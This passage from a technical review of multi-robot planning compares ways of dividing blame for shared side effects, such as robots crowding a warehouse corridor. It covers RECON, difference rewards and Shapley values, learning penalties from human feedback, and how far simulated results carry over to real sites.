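Another weakness is that RECON attaches each share to the robot's own state, such as "in the corridor with a large shelf". The share for that state differs depending on whether the corridor is otherwise empty or full, and the algorithm as published does not specify which value to keep. Whichever value is kept, the robot's penalty is fixed and cannot depend on who else is in the corridor at that moment. For example, four robots with large shelves each receive a penalty of 4.0 points. If all four have an equally good way round, all four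 take it, although one could have stayed in the corridor.

### Difference rewards

The older and simpler approach is the difference reward, which compares the team's result with what it would have been without one member. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a version of this as the change in the team's score if the member "had never existed", and names it the wonderful life utility. Proper and Tumer (2012), in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, write it as

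Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z − zᵢ)

where G is the team's score, z is everything the members do, and z − zᵢ is the same with member i taking a default action instead.

In the corridor, let G be the joint penalty and the default be carrying no shelf. Robots 1 and 2 then receive 11.0 − 6.9 = 4.1 points each, and robot 3 receives none. These shares total 8.1 rather than the full 11.0 because the logarithmic penalty rises less with the second shelf than with the first. The shortfall matters if the shares must account for the whole penalty, but it does not affect a robot's choice of route. The penalty the other robots would have caused without it does not depend on its choice, so any choice that lowers the joint penalty lowers the robot's own share by the same amount.

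Proper and Tumer tested the idea on simulated air traffic. Their learning agents were points near airports that set the spacing between approaching aircraft, with zero spacing as the default. The score counted minutes of delay and the square of the number of landings above an airport's capacity. The penalty for crowding therefore rises faster as crowding worsens, whereas RECON's levels off. They could not calculate the difference exactly, so they trained neural networks on 10,000 random examples to estimate it. With 395 agents and 14,295 flights, agents that learned from the estimated difference did far better than agents that learned from the team's score or from local information alone.

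*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) identifies two practical obstacles. The first is the need for either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to the same situation and try something else. The second is that the choice of default can cause trouble. RECON avoids the first only by assuming that the central program already has the penalty function.

The choice of default would matter in a warehouse too. A robot in the corridor with a large shelf looks responsible if the default is carrying no shelf, but blameless if the default is standing still there with the same shelf. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) selects the default at random from the agent's past actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. But if a robot had always driven through the corridor, its default would also be to drive through the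 corridor.

Difference rewards fail when no single robot can change the outcome. For example, if four large shelves fill a corridor that two would block, removing any one shelf leaves it blocked, so with an all-or-nothing penalty every robot's difference is zero.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, solves this by considering every possible group of robots instead of only the full fleet. For each group without robot i, one calculates how much the penalty rises when i joins, then takes a weighted average:

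φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of robots, S is a group that excludes i, |S| is its size and v(S) is the penalty the group would cause by itself. The weights make φᵢ the average amount that robot i would add to the penalty on arrival if the robots entered the corridor one at a time in a random order.

Three robots can arrive in six orders. Robot 1 adds 6.9 points in the three orders where it comes before robot 2, and 4.1 in the three where it comes after. Robots 1 and 2 each average 5.5 points, and robot 3 adds nothing in any order.

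| Rule | Each robot with a large shelf | Robot with the small shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON | 4.0 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| Difference reward, compared with no shelf | 4.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 0 | 11.0 |

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists three attractive properties of this division: the shares add up to the whole amount, robots that contribute equally receive equal shares, and a robot that contributes nothing receives nothing. RECON has only the first two properties.

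*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several such rules for dividing the reward a team loses by acting badly. In one test, four agents moved along a graph and lost points at each step unless a minimum number of them were on its lower level. All four stayed on the upper level. When the minimum was one, the rule that assesses each agent separately, which works like a difference reward, assigned each of them the entire loss, so the blame added up to four times the loss. When the minimum was two or more, it assigned no blame. The Shapley shares added up to the loss in every case.

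However, Triantafyllou and colleagues showed that under Shapley values, an agent's share of the penalty can rise when it switches to a policy that improves the team's result. They proved that no rule can prevent this while keeping the three properties above. If a fleet's robots learn from their shares, a robot could be penalized for a change that helps the team.

The usual objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Twenty-five robots form more than 33 million possible groups and 100 robots form about 10³⁰, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian reject Shapley values partly because they do not scale. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which studies teams of software agents, also treats the exact calculation as intractable. It instead removes one agent at a time and compares the results, which is again a difference reward.

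The exact Shapley values are easy to calculate for the penalty in RECON's own tests, though. That penalty depends only on how many robots carry each kind of load, so robots with the same load must receive equal shares. If N robots carry large shelves in the corridor, each one's Shapley value is the penalty for large shelves divided by N, however many other robots there are. The amount of computation would be an obstacle if the penalty depended on which particular robots met.

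RECON also assigns blame when no robot could have cleared the corridor alone. With four large shelves, one small one and an all-or-nothing penalty of 10, no robot could have reduced the penalty by itself, so RECON assigns 2 points to each of the five robots. That is better than blaming nobody, but the Shapley value would assign 2.5 points to each robot with a large shelf and none to the robot with the small one.

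### Corridors, garbage bins and coral

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated domains. In each, a robot loses one point per step and earns 100 for finishing its job. Moves succeed 80 per cent of the time; otherwise, the robot slides into a neighbouring cell.

The warehouse is a version of RWARE on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Each robot has to find its assigned shelf, which may be big or small, take it to a counter for processing and bring it back. Harm occurs when several robots carry shelves in the same narrow corridor, where human workers need to pass, and the amount of harm depends on the number and size of the shelves. Loaded robots must use the corridors in RWARE, but in this version the shelves stand in another part of the building, so a robot can do its job without using the corridors. Robots may therefore be able to avoid harm with little or no loss in task performance.

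The kitchen is adapted from Overcooked-AI and has the same number of cells. A fifth of the robots clean and the rest cook tomato and onion soup. Harm occurs when a robot carries food or dishes for the soup near a garbage bin. Cleaners can also help by emptying waste into a bin farther away.

In the underwater domain, robots modelled on salps (sea animals that link up in chains) collect chemical samples on a 20-by-20 grid. Harm occurs when several robots carrying samples are close to coral.

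Each domain has five layouts, which differ only in the position of the corridors, bins or coral. Holding the rest constant makes methods easier to compare, but five variations on one floor plan give little idea of how RECON would perform in a different building.

### What RECON was up against

The simplest comparison was with robots that kept their original policies and ignored side effects. The other comparisons were with adapted versions of difference rewards and of the considerate reward, under which a robot also takes others into account.

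The adapted difference reward was a weak baseline. Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared each robot with the most harmful alternative open to it, rather than with a harmless default. They intended this to assign blame aggressively and make the robots more cautious, but subtracting the larger penalty of a worse alternative leaves less blame. In the three-robot example, robot 3 would receive a penalty of −2.9, which is a reward for not carrying a large shelf. Robots 1 and 2 would receive penalties of 4.1 each, or none if keeping the same shelf counts as an alternative. In the warehouse and the kitchen, this version did no better than ignoring side effects. That result is poor evidence against ordinary difference rewards, which were not in the comparison.

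The adapted considerate reward had a similar problem, because it leaves out the robot's own share of the penalty. In the example, the remainder is 7.0 for each robot with a large shelf and 7.9 for the robot with the small one, so the robot with the small shelf receives the largest penalty even though it is blameless.

The researchers also scored every method with the same penalty formula that RECON uses to assign blame. The scores show how well each method reduced that penalty, and the researchers did not use simulated workers' waiting times as an independent check.

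### Changing only some of the robots

With 25 robots in each domain, Rustagi and Saisubramanian ranked the robots by blame and let only the highest-ranked ones plan again, varying the share from 10 per cent of the fleet to all of it. In the warehouse and near the coral, the penalty stopped falling once about half the robots had new policies, but in the kitchen it fell steadily. The added constant distorts RECON's output except for the ranking, which may help explain why the method worked despite assigning part of the penalty to blameless robots.

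Replanning for only some of the robots also keeps identical robots from all making the same detour. If two of four robots leave the corridor, the penalty falls from 16.1 to 11.0. This may not help a worker in a narrow corridor, because two large shelves could block it as completely as four.

The researchers let half the robots replan in their remaining simulations. Letting all of them replan cut the penalties by more than another 60 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement levelling off at half, unless the drop came mainly from other fleet sizes or from the extended versions of RECON described below. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider it impractical to update every robot in a large system. But a fleet manager that already sends each robot its routes could probably send all of them new ones, so an operator should not treat half as the limit.

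New plans can cause harm in new places. Suppose two robots leave a blocked corridor and both choose another narrow corridor that no robot had used before. RECON assigned no blame for that corridor because the original plans caused no harm there. Repeating the whole process would catch the problem, but it takes much longer, and another round can make the plans worse.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead trained a model to predict blame in unfamiliar situations. In the warehouse, the model uses the size of the robot's shelf, the stage of the job and whether the robot is in a corridor. It can learn from blame in one corridor that large shelves are undesirable in every corridor. They trained one version on the assigned blame alone and another on the counterfactual neighbours as well. Both versions reduced the penalty more than the other methods in all three domains, and the extra data helped in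 only a few cases.

The prediction can also make robots too cautious. Its inputs do not include the other robots, so it cannot distinguish a large shelf that joins three others from one that passes through an empty corridor at night.

### Run times for 100 robots

Planning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots, which ranged from 10 to 100. The considerate reward was fastest, followed by difference rewards, RECON and then the two versions with predictions. The gap was small even at 100 robots, and a slower calculation does little harm because the robots are not yet moving. Rustagi and Saisubramanian still list this growth as a challenge on their poster about *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems using Blame Assignment*.

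Steady growth in run time is a real advantage over methods whose run time rises sharply. It depends on the assumption that no robot affects another's movements, so each can plan alone. On a 15 by 15 grid, 100 robots would occupy up to 44 per cent of the 225 cells. Real robots packed that tightly would hardly move, and most of the planning would go into keeping them apart, but the simulated robots can drive as though the others were not there. The run times therefore cover only the division of blame and the separate plans, and an operator would have to add the time needed to find routes without collisions.

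### Two robots on a real floor

Rustagi and Saisubramanian ran their test with real robots on two TurtleBots, small wheeled machines common in laboratories. Crosses marked the places where the robots did harm. Blame assignment cut the share of harmful states from 40.3 to 10.3 per cent, whereas the considerate reward raised it to 46.8 per cent.

The paper and the project page describe the robots' job differently. The paper places the test in the underwater domain, where the crosses would stand for coral. On their project page, Rustagi and Saisubramanian call it a warehouse scenario in which the robots carry boxes of different sizes, shown as different colours. The robots' movements may be the same in both settings, but the result means something different in each, because coral stays in place while a worker in a corridor moves about and may need to get through at any moment. The test included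 no workers, and the crosses did not move.

The test also involves little blame assignment, because a single robot on a cross incurs the penalty. A designer who knew where the crosses were could get a similar result without dividing a shared penalty, by giving each robot a fixed penalty for driving over them. The result is useful evidence that real robots can follow the revised plans. A harder test would penalise the robots only when both were in the same passage.

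### A ranking that changes with the situation

RECON always puts the delivery first and takes no account of collisions. Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, change both, though without using blame assignment. Their robots do not know at first which ranking of goals applies. In the simulated warehouse there are three possibilities:

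| Situation | Top priority | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog of orders | Finish quickly | Keep the main aisles clear | Avoid areas with people |
| Congestion | Keep the main aisles clear | Finish quickly | Avoid areas with people |
| Human traffic | Avoid areas with people | Keep the main aisles clear | Finish quickly |

Two robots must reach a pair of checkpoints at the same moment to find out which situation they are in, because one robot cannot see enough of the aisles alone. The fleet then plans its routes with a form of conflict-based search that compares plans by the top priority first and uses the other priorities only to break ties. With five robots, the search found the best plan within five seconds in all 15 test problems from three domains. Five real robots also carried out the whole process, but in the underwater domain.

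In a corridor shared with people, the robots can now give people priority over deliveries, and their plans keep them from colliding with one another. But the planner calculates each robot's penalties separately and adds them up, so four large shelves in a corridor incur four times the penalty of one. It can no longer represent a passage that becomes blocked only when the second shelf arrives.

The ranking also stays the same for the whole run. If the robots find a backlog, avoiding people remains their last priority, even when a worker walks into the aisles a minute later.

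## Learning from human feedback and from neighbouring robots

RECON can divide a joint penalty among robots only after someone has specified it. On a new site, people may not know which combinations of robots will bother them until the robots are running. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that learn the penalty from people's answers and then choose their moves jointly with neighbouring robots. People can also rearrange the site or rank goals differently for different parts of the floor.

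### Asking people about joint moves

The method first uses a simulator to show a person what several robots are doing at one moment, such as two entering the same corridor. The person approves or disapproves of this combination of actions. An approved combination gets a penalty of zero, and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty that the designer chose for the task.

There are too many combinations of state and move for a person to judge them all. A robot on a floor of five by five cells, with or without a box, has 50 states and, with four possible moves, 200 combinations. Two such robots have 200², or 40,000, and seven have about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. At five seconds an answer, judging every combination for just two robots would take a person about 56 hours. The simulator therefore presents a limited number of combinations to a person and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes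 of many decision trees, to predict the other answers.

The system can pick its questions for the person at random or take them from trips the robots make while mostly following their original plans. Random questions cover every kind of situation, including many that never arise. Questions taken from trips waste less of the person's time, but once the robots change their plans to avoid harm, they meet situations that nobody has judged.

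### Agreeing on a move

The robots learn by Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a table of the total reward to expect from each action in each state. Every robot has such a table for its own task. In each group of neighbours, one robot also keeps a table of the harm to expect from each combination of the group's moves. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each robot rules out the actions that would cost its own task more than the slack allows.
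2. It sends the list of remaining actions to its neighbours.
3. The neighbours exchange messages to find the combination with the least total harm.
4. The robots make those moves, and the simulator returns their task rewards and the predicted penalty.
5. The robots update their tables.

For a group l, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a\*) ]

where s and a are the states and moves of the whole group, r is its penalty for this step, s′ is the situation that follows and a\* is the combination the neighbours would choose there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the table. The total harm is the sum over all the groups.

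The robots compute and combine their messages with a method called Max-Sum. Suppose robots A, B and C work in a row of three rooms, and any two neighbours who push boxes at the same moment cause 10 points of harm. A has to push now, because waiting would exceed its slack, while B and C can push or wait. A's message to B gives 10 points of harm if B pushes and none if B waits. C's message to B gives no harm in either case, since C can wait whenever B pushes. B adds the two messages and gets 10 points for pushing and none for waiting, so it waits. C can then push.

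Choosing together also frees the four considerate robots that stayed in the blocked corridor because none could clear it alone. If they form one group and have enough slack for a detour, they can choose to have one stay and the other three go round.

### Noisy boxes and crowded corridors

In the box-pushing task, each robot has its own area and must push a box to its goal as quickly as possible. One robot pushing a box over a noisy part of the floor makes negligible noise, but neighbouring robots that do so at the same time incur a penalty of 10. In the painting task, robots paint separate areas of a building where people also work. If more than one robot enters a narrow corridor, the penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby. This task closely resembles the blocked corridor, and its state includes whether a person is nearby.

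Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of robot that learn alone. The first receives an equal share of its group's penalty. The second is given its own individual penalty, which would be hard to obtain in practice because the robots cause the harm together.

With six robots pushing boxes, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects, while equal shares removed about 50 per cent and reduced task value more. The robots always kept at least 90 per cent of their original task value. With five painting robots, coordination tended to beat equal shares only when the allowed slack exceeded 40 per cent of the task's value, although the robots gave up less than 5 per cent of that value.

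The step-by-step slack rule explains much of this difference. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, a robot may use only a twentieth of its slack at each step, so a slack of 40 per cent allows a loss of 2 per cent per step.

In another test, the researchers set the slack to the task's full value and varied the number of robots pushing boxes. The table shows how much of their task value the robots gave up on average.

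| Robots | Coordinated | Equal shares | Ready-made penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

Coordination left the fewest side effects at every fleet size. Its best result was a 90 per cent reduction with seven robots, but those robots gave up more than a third of their task value, a loss few operators would accept to avoid some noise. The researchers conclude that the method works without using much slack, but this is true only of the smaller fleets. The seven robots also had larger areas, of seven by seven cells, so their greater loss may have come from longer trips, which have more steps where a little value can be lost.

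The loss can also be uneven. Among the four robots with equal shares, one lost 21.6 per cent of its task value and the others lost less than 4 per cent each.

These figures assume that the robots know the true penalty. When five robots had to learn it from answers to questions, asking more random questions improved the results in the box-pushing task, which came close to those with a perfect penalty. Questions taken from the robots' trips gave erratic results. In the painting task, both kinds of question halved the side effects once enough were asked.

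### Why the method stays small

Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected this kind of coordination for large fleets. It is manageable when harm arises between pairs. Seven robots in a row form six neighbouring pairs, and six tables of 40,000 entries are easy to store. But a corridor can involve every robot trying to use it. A table for four robots has 1.6 billion entries, and people would have to judge combinations of four robots at a time.

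The method also requires each robot's neighbours to be known in advance. This is easy when each robot stays in its own room, but a warehouse robot's neighbours may change every few seconds. Choudhury and colleagues leave such changing groups to future work. Because the robots must agree again at every step, a lost message could leave one of them choosing its action from outdated information.

### Mistaken answers

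Choudhury and colleagues assume that people's answers contain no mistakes. Random mistakes would have a limited effect if the robots got enough answers. For example, if one answer in five is wrong, a harmful combination with a true penalty of 10 gets an average penalty of 8 and a harmless one gets 2, so the robots would still choose the harmless one.

Noise can do more harm when there are fewer answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that standard methods averaged 6.2 safety violations with accurate ratings and 23.4 when the ratings contained 30 per cent random noise. The paper's method, which accounts for uncertainty in the ratings, averaged 0.4 at that noise level.

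Mistakes shared by everyone who gives feedback are worse than individual ones, because collecting more answers only repeats them. Feedback on the robots' joint side effects seems especially prone to shared mistakes. A packer who sees one robot go by has no reason to object, and may not know that three more are blocking the far end of the corridor.

When people give feedback matters too. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot fetched and carried for them. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

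The prompted group gave about nine answers each, compared with five in the other group, and 93 per cent of them were positive, compared with 78 per cent. But the volunteered answers agreed better with a later questionnaire about how safe people had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suspect that the prompts encouraged approval because they appeared just as the robot finished a job. The wording may also have contributed, since the robot always stopped a metre away, which was in a sense "sufficient".

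The simulator in the coordinated method also determines when to request feedback. It shows the person the exact situation, which should reduce the problem, but an operator could still add a button for workers to press when something bothers them. Only one of the 20 earlier experiments the researchers reviewed measured how safe people felt.

One weakness of a feedback button is that people press it late. *GAINS* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, subtracts a point for the step just before a person takes over and allows for variation in people's timing. In a corridor with several robots, pressing the button two seconds late could penalise a robot that had only just arrived.

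### Richer feedback

A thumbs down tells a robot that its action was wrong, but not what it should have done. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) compared this kind of approval feedback with others for a single simulated robot, including ranking two actions and correcting the robot by stepping in with a better one. Corrections needed the fewest answers to reduce side effects and approval needed many more, but corrections required someone to watch the robot constantly.

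The program chooses both which situation to ask a person about and what kind of feedback to request. It asks more often where earlier answers contradicted its predictions, and weighs what it could learn against the person's effort. In a simulated city where some damage to the grass was unavoidable, the robot's average cost of reaching its goal rose from 36 to 49. The method assumes that every answer is accurate.

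Combining several kinds of feedback can make up for errors in one of them. *MAVRL* (2026) found this for three of the four kinds it tested, but errors in demonstrations remained a problem. A robot can also look for gaps in what people have taught it and ask about those, as in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026).

*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a team of three cooks to make salads in a version of the video game Overcooked. Up to five times during training, a person watches recordings and comments in ordinary words, for example that the red chef should fetch the onion. A language model turns the comment into an extra reward for the cook it concerns. The comment gains weight if the team's score on its original task then rises, and loses weight otherwise. When the researchers kept submitting the false comment that there was nothing to improve, the team did only slightly worse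 than one trained without comments.

That was a mild test, since such a comment contains little to reward. More importantly, the safeguard that filters out bad advice about the task could also discard good advice about side effects. A comment such as "keep the corridor clear for the packers" does not help the team deliver more, so the cooks would give it less weight unless the score happened to be rising anyway. Comments about harm need a separate check, such as whether people in the corridor now wait less.

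### Changing the site

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, leave the robot's goals alone and change its surroundings. The robot plans its task as usual and shows a person some sample trips. If these do more harm than the person will tolerate, the person chooses the change with the greatest benefit:

benefit = harm before − harm after − cost of the change

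The robot receives the new map and replans. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, or the harm has not decreased, the person undoes the change and tries another. The process stops when the harm is tolerable, no remaining change is worth making, or no changes are left.

Suppose a robot pushes a box over three cells of a ten-cell rug, causing 5 points of harm per cell. In the researchers' test, laying a protective sheet deducts 0.2 points for each of the rug's ten cells, and removing the rug deducts 0.4 for each. Either would prevent all 15 points of harm. The net benefit is 15 − 2 = 13 for the sheet and 15 − 4 = 11 for removal, so the person lays the sheet.

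The robot's plan stays the same because its model never included the rug. Moving the packing bench away from the corridor would work the same way. No one would have to retrain or retest the robots, and deliveries would take the same time as before.

In the simulation, a program played the person, who could change the room in 24 ways. After seeing at most five trips, the program found a change that removed the harm completely. For comparison, the researchers gave a robot up to 500 approvals and disapprovals. This feedback did not help when the robot used it without generalising, because the robot replaced each disapproved action with another that was just as bad. A classifier that generalised from the feedback reduced the harm, but less than changing the room did.

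The advantage grows with fleet size. In a second test, up to 300 simulated cars drove through a town with potholes, and filling a hole helped every car that passed. Choosing from a shortlist of four changes took about eight minutes for 300 cars. Feedback at the same rate as before would have required up to 150,000 answers.

However, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add up the harm each car does on its own and assume that a change creates no new coordination problem. But in a warehouse, closing one corridor may crowd the next. An operator could use the joint penalty in the formula and recalculate all the robots' routes before moving anything. Someone also has to think of the possible changes, and the method excludes safety-critical harm.

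People may be willing to help robots. In surveys with 180 valid responses each, 74 per cent said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 93 per cent said they would fit a pothole sensor to a self-driving car. Among those willing to use the sheet, 64 per cent would pay $10 for it. However, the surveys asked about imagined products for the home and the road, and warehouse workers usually can't rearrange the floor themselves.

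People can also give a robot feedback by rearranging the room. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay a robot arm's movement while a person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. The arm's path stays fixed, so only the moved objects can explain why the movement became acceptable. In one scene, a cup stood beside a laptop that the arm should avoid. None of the models could learn from corrected arm movements that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned it when the laptop was moved. The researchers made these edits themselves and have not yet tested the idea with users.

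### Different rankings in different places

A ranking of goals that suits one part of a warehouse may fail in another. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025), a robot therefore changes its ranking as it moves between areas, called contexts. The simulated warehouse has three contexts.

| Area | Top priority | Next | Last |
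|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary floor | Deliver quickly | Avoid damage from slipping | Avoid inconveniencing workers |
| Slippery tiles | Avoid damage from slipping | Deliver quickly | Avoid inconveniencing workers |
| Narrow corridors with workers | Avoid inconveniencing workers | Deliver quickly | Avoid damage from slipping |

The program makes a plan for each ranking as if that ranking applied everywhere, then uses each plan only in the areas where its ranking applies. These plans may conflict. For example, if the quickest route from an ordinary cell leads into a workers' corridor, and the corridor's plan sends the robot straight back out, the robot will go in and out forever.

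To find such conflicts, the program gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state a starting value of 0. It then repeatedly updates the states other than the goal with

V(s) = γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where π is the combined plan. If moves never fail, a state three steps from the goal ends up with γ³. The two cells in the loop lead only to each other, so their values stay at 0. Any state with a value of 0 has no way to the goal.

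To resolve a conflict, the program ranks the areas by importance. It keeps the plans for the more important areas and makes new ones for the least important area in the conflict and any ranked below it. If the conflict remains, it also makes a new plan for the next area up. This always succeeds if a plan without conflicts exists.

In the warehouse tests, the combined plans without this repair had a conflict rate of 34 per cent, and the robot completed 83 per cent of its trips. With the repair, the plans had no conflicts and the robot completed every trip. A small real robot also needed the repair to reach its goal.

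If nobody has marked which ranking applies where, the program can infer this from ten example trips by an expert. It checks which ranking would have led to the expert's moves. With simulated experts, the robot completed 96 per cent of its trips in the warehouse but only 63 per cent in a taxi task, where results varied widely. The plans contained no conflicts, but this guarantees only that the robot has some chance of reaching its goal.

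All these tests used one robot, so the rankings do not change when a second shelf enters a corridor. The warehouse ranking puts slippery tiles first, ordinary floor second and workers' corridors last. A corridor that is both wet and full of workers therefore counts as slippery tiles, where inconvenience to workers has the lowest priority. In a conflict, the program also changes the plan for the workers' corridors first. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing priorities is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. An operator who wants to give people priority in that wet corridor would have to rank workers' corridors first.

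## What a simulated result can show about a real site

A method that cuts the penalty for side effects by 60 per cent in a simulated warehouse may not make a real one safer, even if the simulated result is correct, because the simulation's assumptions may not hold at the real site.

### From a lower penalty to a safer warehouse

For the result to carry over, all of the following have to be true:

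1. The penalty reflects harm that people at the site actually suffer.
2. Real robots using the method move, and get in one another's way, much as the simulated ones did.
3. The site's layout, orders and mix of robots are similar enough to those in the simulation.
4. The method does not increase some other harm, such as collisions or strain.
5. The harm it reduces is a danger to people and not only an inconvenience.

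If an operator is 90 per cent sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are unrelated, the operator should be only 59 per cent sure that all five are true. In practice the doubts are usually related, so the figure is rough, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up.

Some of these premises are cheap to check. For example, before buying anything, an operator can time how long people wait at a corridor and compare the penalty with their experience. Checking whether real robots behave like simulated ones requires several real robots.

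### Six assumptions and three real cases

Research on joint side effects relies on assumptions that simplify the problem. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the program monitoring the fleet knows the penalty, that a lone robot does little or no harm, and that no robot affects another's movements. Choudhury and colleagues let the robots learn the penalty from human feedback, but assume that the feedback contains no errors. They also assume that the robots' actions cause harm immediately, if at all, and that the harm is never catastrophic.

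The table compares these assumptions with the warehouse fire at Erith, the 2019 accident in which a changed map sent an AGV into a worker's area, and the strains that seem to come from a faster pace of work. The answers are judgements because the public accounts of all three are incomplete.

| Assumption | Erith fire | Remapped AGV | Injuries from work pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor knows the harm | In part | No | No |
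| Harm is immediate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm is not catastrophic | No | No | Mostly |
| A lone robot is harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robots never obstruct one another | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback has no errors | Unknown | No | No |

At Erith, three robots collided. A model in which each robot drives as though the others were absent cannot represent such a collision or a fire that follows from it. A penalty based on how many robots are in one place would be the same whether a collision dented a robot or forced people to evacuate the building.

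The AGV accident involved one vehicle, so dividing blame among robots would not have helped. The monitor would probably have missed the danger, because the map listed the area as free. Human feedback might also have failed, because someone judging the AGV's move from the map would have approved it.

Injuries from work pace fit the idea of a joint side effect, because a whole fleet can rush a picker while a single robot that brings a shelf every few minutes cannot. The strain builds up over weeks, so a method that asks people to judge one moment at a time would miss it. Workers at Amazon's robotic sites described the job as less exhausting even though minor injuries were more common there, so their approval could have been a misleading guide for the robots. Better coordination might make this harm worse, because a fleet with fewer jams can deliver shelves faster.

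These cases are a harsh test because accident records cover injuries and leave out minor delays such as a 30-second wait. The blocked corridor fits most of the assumptions, although loaded robots in a narrow corridor would also delay one another. The methods could plausibly reduce inconveniences that someone has already identified, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent accidents like those at Erith or on the packed floor.

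### What a simulation can establish

One simulated failure is enough to refute the claim that a method never fails under the simulated conditions. In Cao's three-day simulation of 300 robots, one method collapsed after about 30 hours and completed less than 40 per cent of its tasks. An operator considering that method knows from this to watch for deadlocks that build up slowly. The simulation does not show how often such a collapse would happen on a real site, because Cao chose how often messages got lost and how often people stopped the robots.

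A simulated failure can be an artefact of the simulator. In *A ROS 2-based Navigation and Simulation Stack for the Robotino*, Borse, Viehmann and colleagues (2024) found that their simulated robots' wheels slipped in ways the real wheels did not.

Simulation is also good for comparing methods under equal conditions, which is hard in a working warehouse because the number and type of orders change from hour to hour. *SOAR* (2026) describes a partial solution in which the new scheduling method controlled the robots in a live warehouse, while rival methods handled the same orders in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of that warehouse.

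Both methods handled the same orders, but the new method ran on real robots and the one it was compared with ran in the digital twin. The new method reduced the average distance each robot travelled by 2.81 per cent. The paper describes the gap between the twin and the real warehouse as marginal, but a 3 per cent error in the twin could create or hide a difference of that size. Running the new method in the twin as well, on the same orders, would measure the error.

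A ranking of methods may not hold even for another simulated task. *DC-Ada* (Alqithami, 2026) compared five ways of running a team of robots with different sensors, allowing each method 200,000 steps. Rescaling the sensor readings gave the best reward in the simulated warehouse, but leaving the original controller unchanged worked best in a mapping task. Alqithami also points out that a controller may treat missing distance readings as free space. On a real floor, a robot could then drive at someone its sensor failed to detect.

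Simulation can also show how planning time grows with the fleet. RECON's run time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots, and with 100 robots it took 12 minutes in the warehouse, 4 minutes in the underwater domain and 205 minutes in the kitchen. The growth rate is more likely to hold at a real site than the run times themselves, which differ about 50-fold between domains. Twelve minutes would be acceptable before a shift but far too slow for a fleet that has to replan as orders arrive, like the real one in Cao's study, which replanned every ten seconds.

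### More robots than in training

A real fleet changes after its designers have tested it. The operator may add robots before the holidays, buy some from another maker, or update only half the fleet. Researchers study part of this problem with cross-play, a test in which separately trained robots have to work together.

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) show how cross-play, which pairs agents that trained with different partners, can expose a weakness. They trained pairs of cooks in a small simulated kitchen based on Overcooked-AI, where a cook lost 0.2 points for each step and 2 for each collision. With IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, all 30 training runs ended with one cook avoiding work while the other fetched the onions. Such a pair scores well together, but when the idle cooks from two different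 pairs are matched, they put almost nothing in the pot.

Their own method, SRPO, trains each agent with a stand-in for its partners that tries to make it fail. The agent learns to maximise its score in the worst case:

worst-case score = min over p of [ U(π, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, q) ]

Here π is the agent's own policy, q is what its partners really do, p is what the stand-in does, and U is the score that π and p achieve together. KL measures how far p departs from q, and a larger τ lets it depart further. Without the KL term, the stand-in could sabotage every task, and the agent would learn not to rely on any partner. An agent that relies on its partner to do all the work scores badly when the stand-in stops working, so it learns to do its share.

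Qu and colleagues trained teams of four robots in RWARE's tiny warehouse and then tested teams of up to ten. For cross-play, half the robots used one policy and half used another. IPPO's deliveries fell quickly as robots were added, which the researchers attribute to more frequent collisions. SRPO did no worse than IPPO with four robots and delivered clearly more with ten. Testing with only four robots would therefore not have shown the main difference between the two methods.

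Crowding accounts for at least some of the drop. The tiny warehouse has 110 cells, so going from four robots to ten leaves 11 cells for each instead of about 27. IPPO also did worse than SRPO when all ten robots shared one policy, so unfamiliar partners cannot be the whole explanation. RWARE cancels colliding moves, so collisions only delay these robots.

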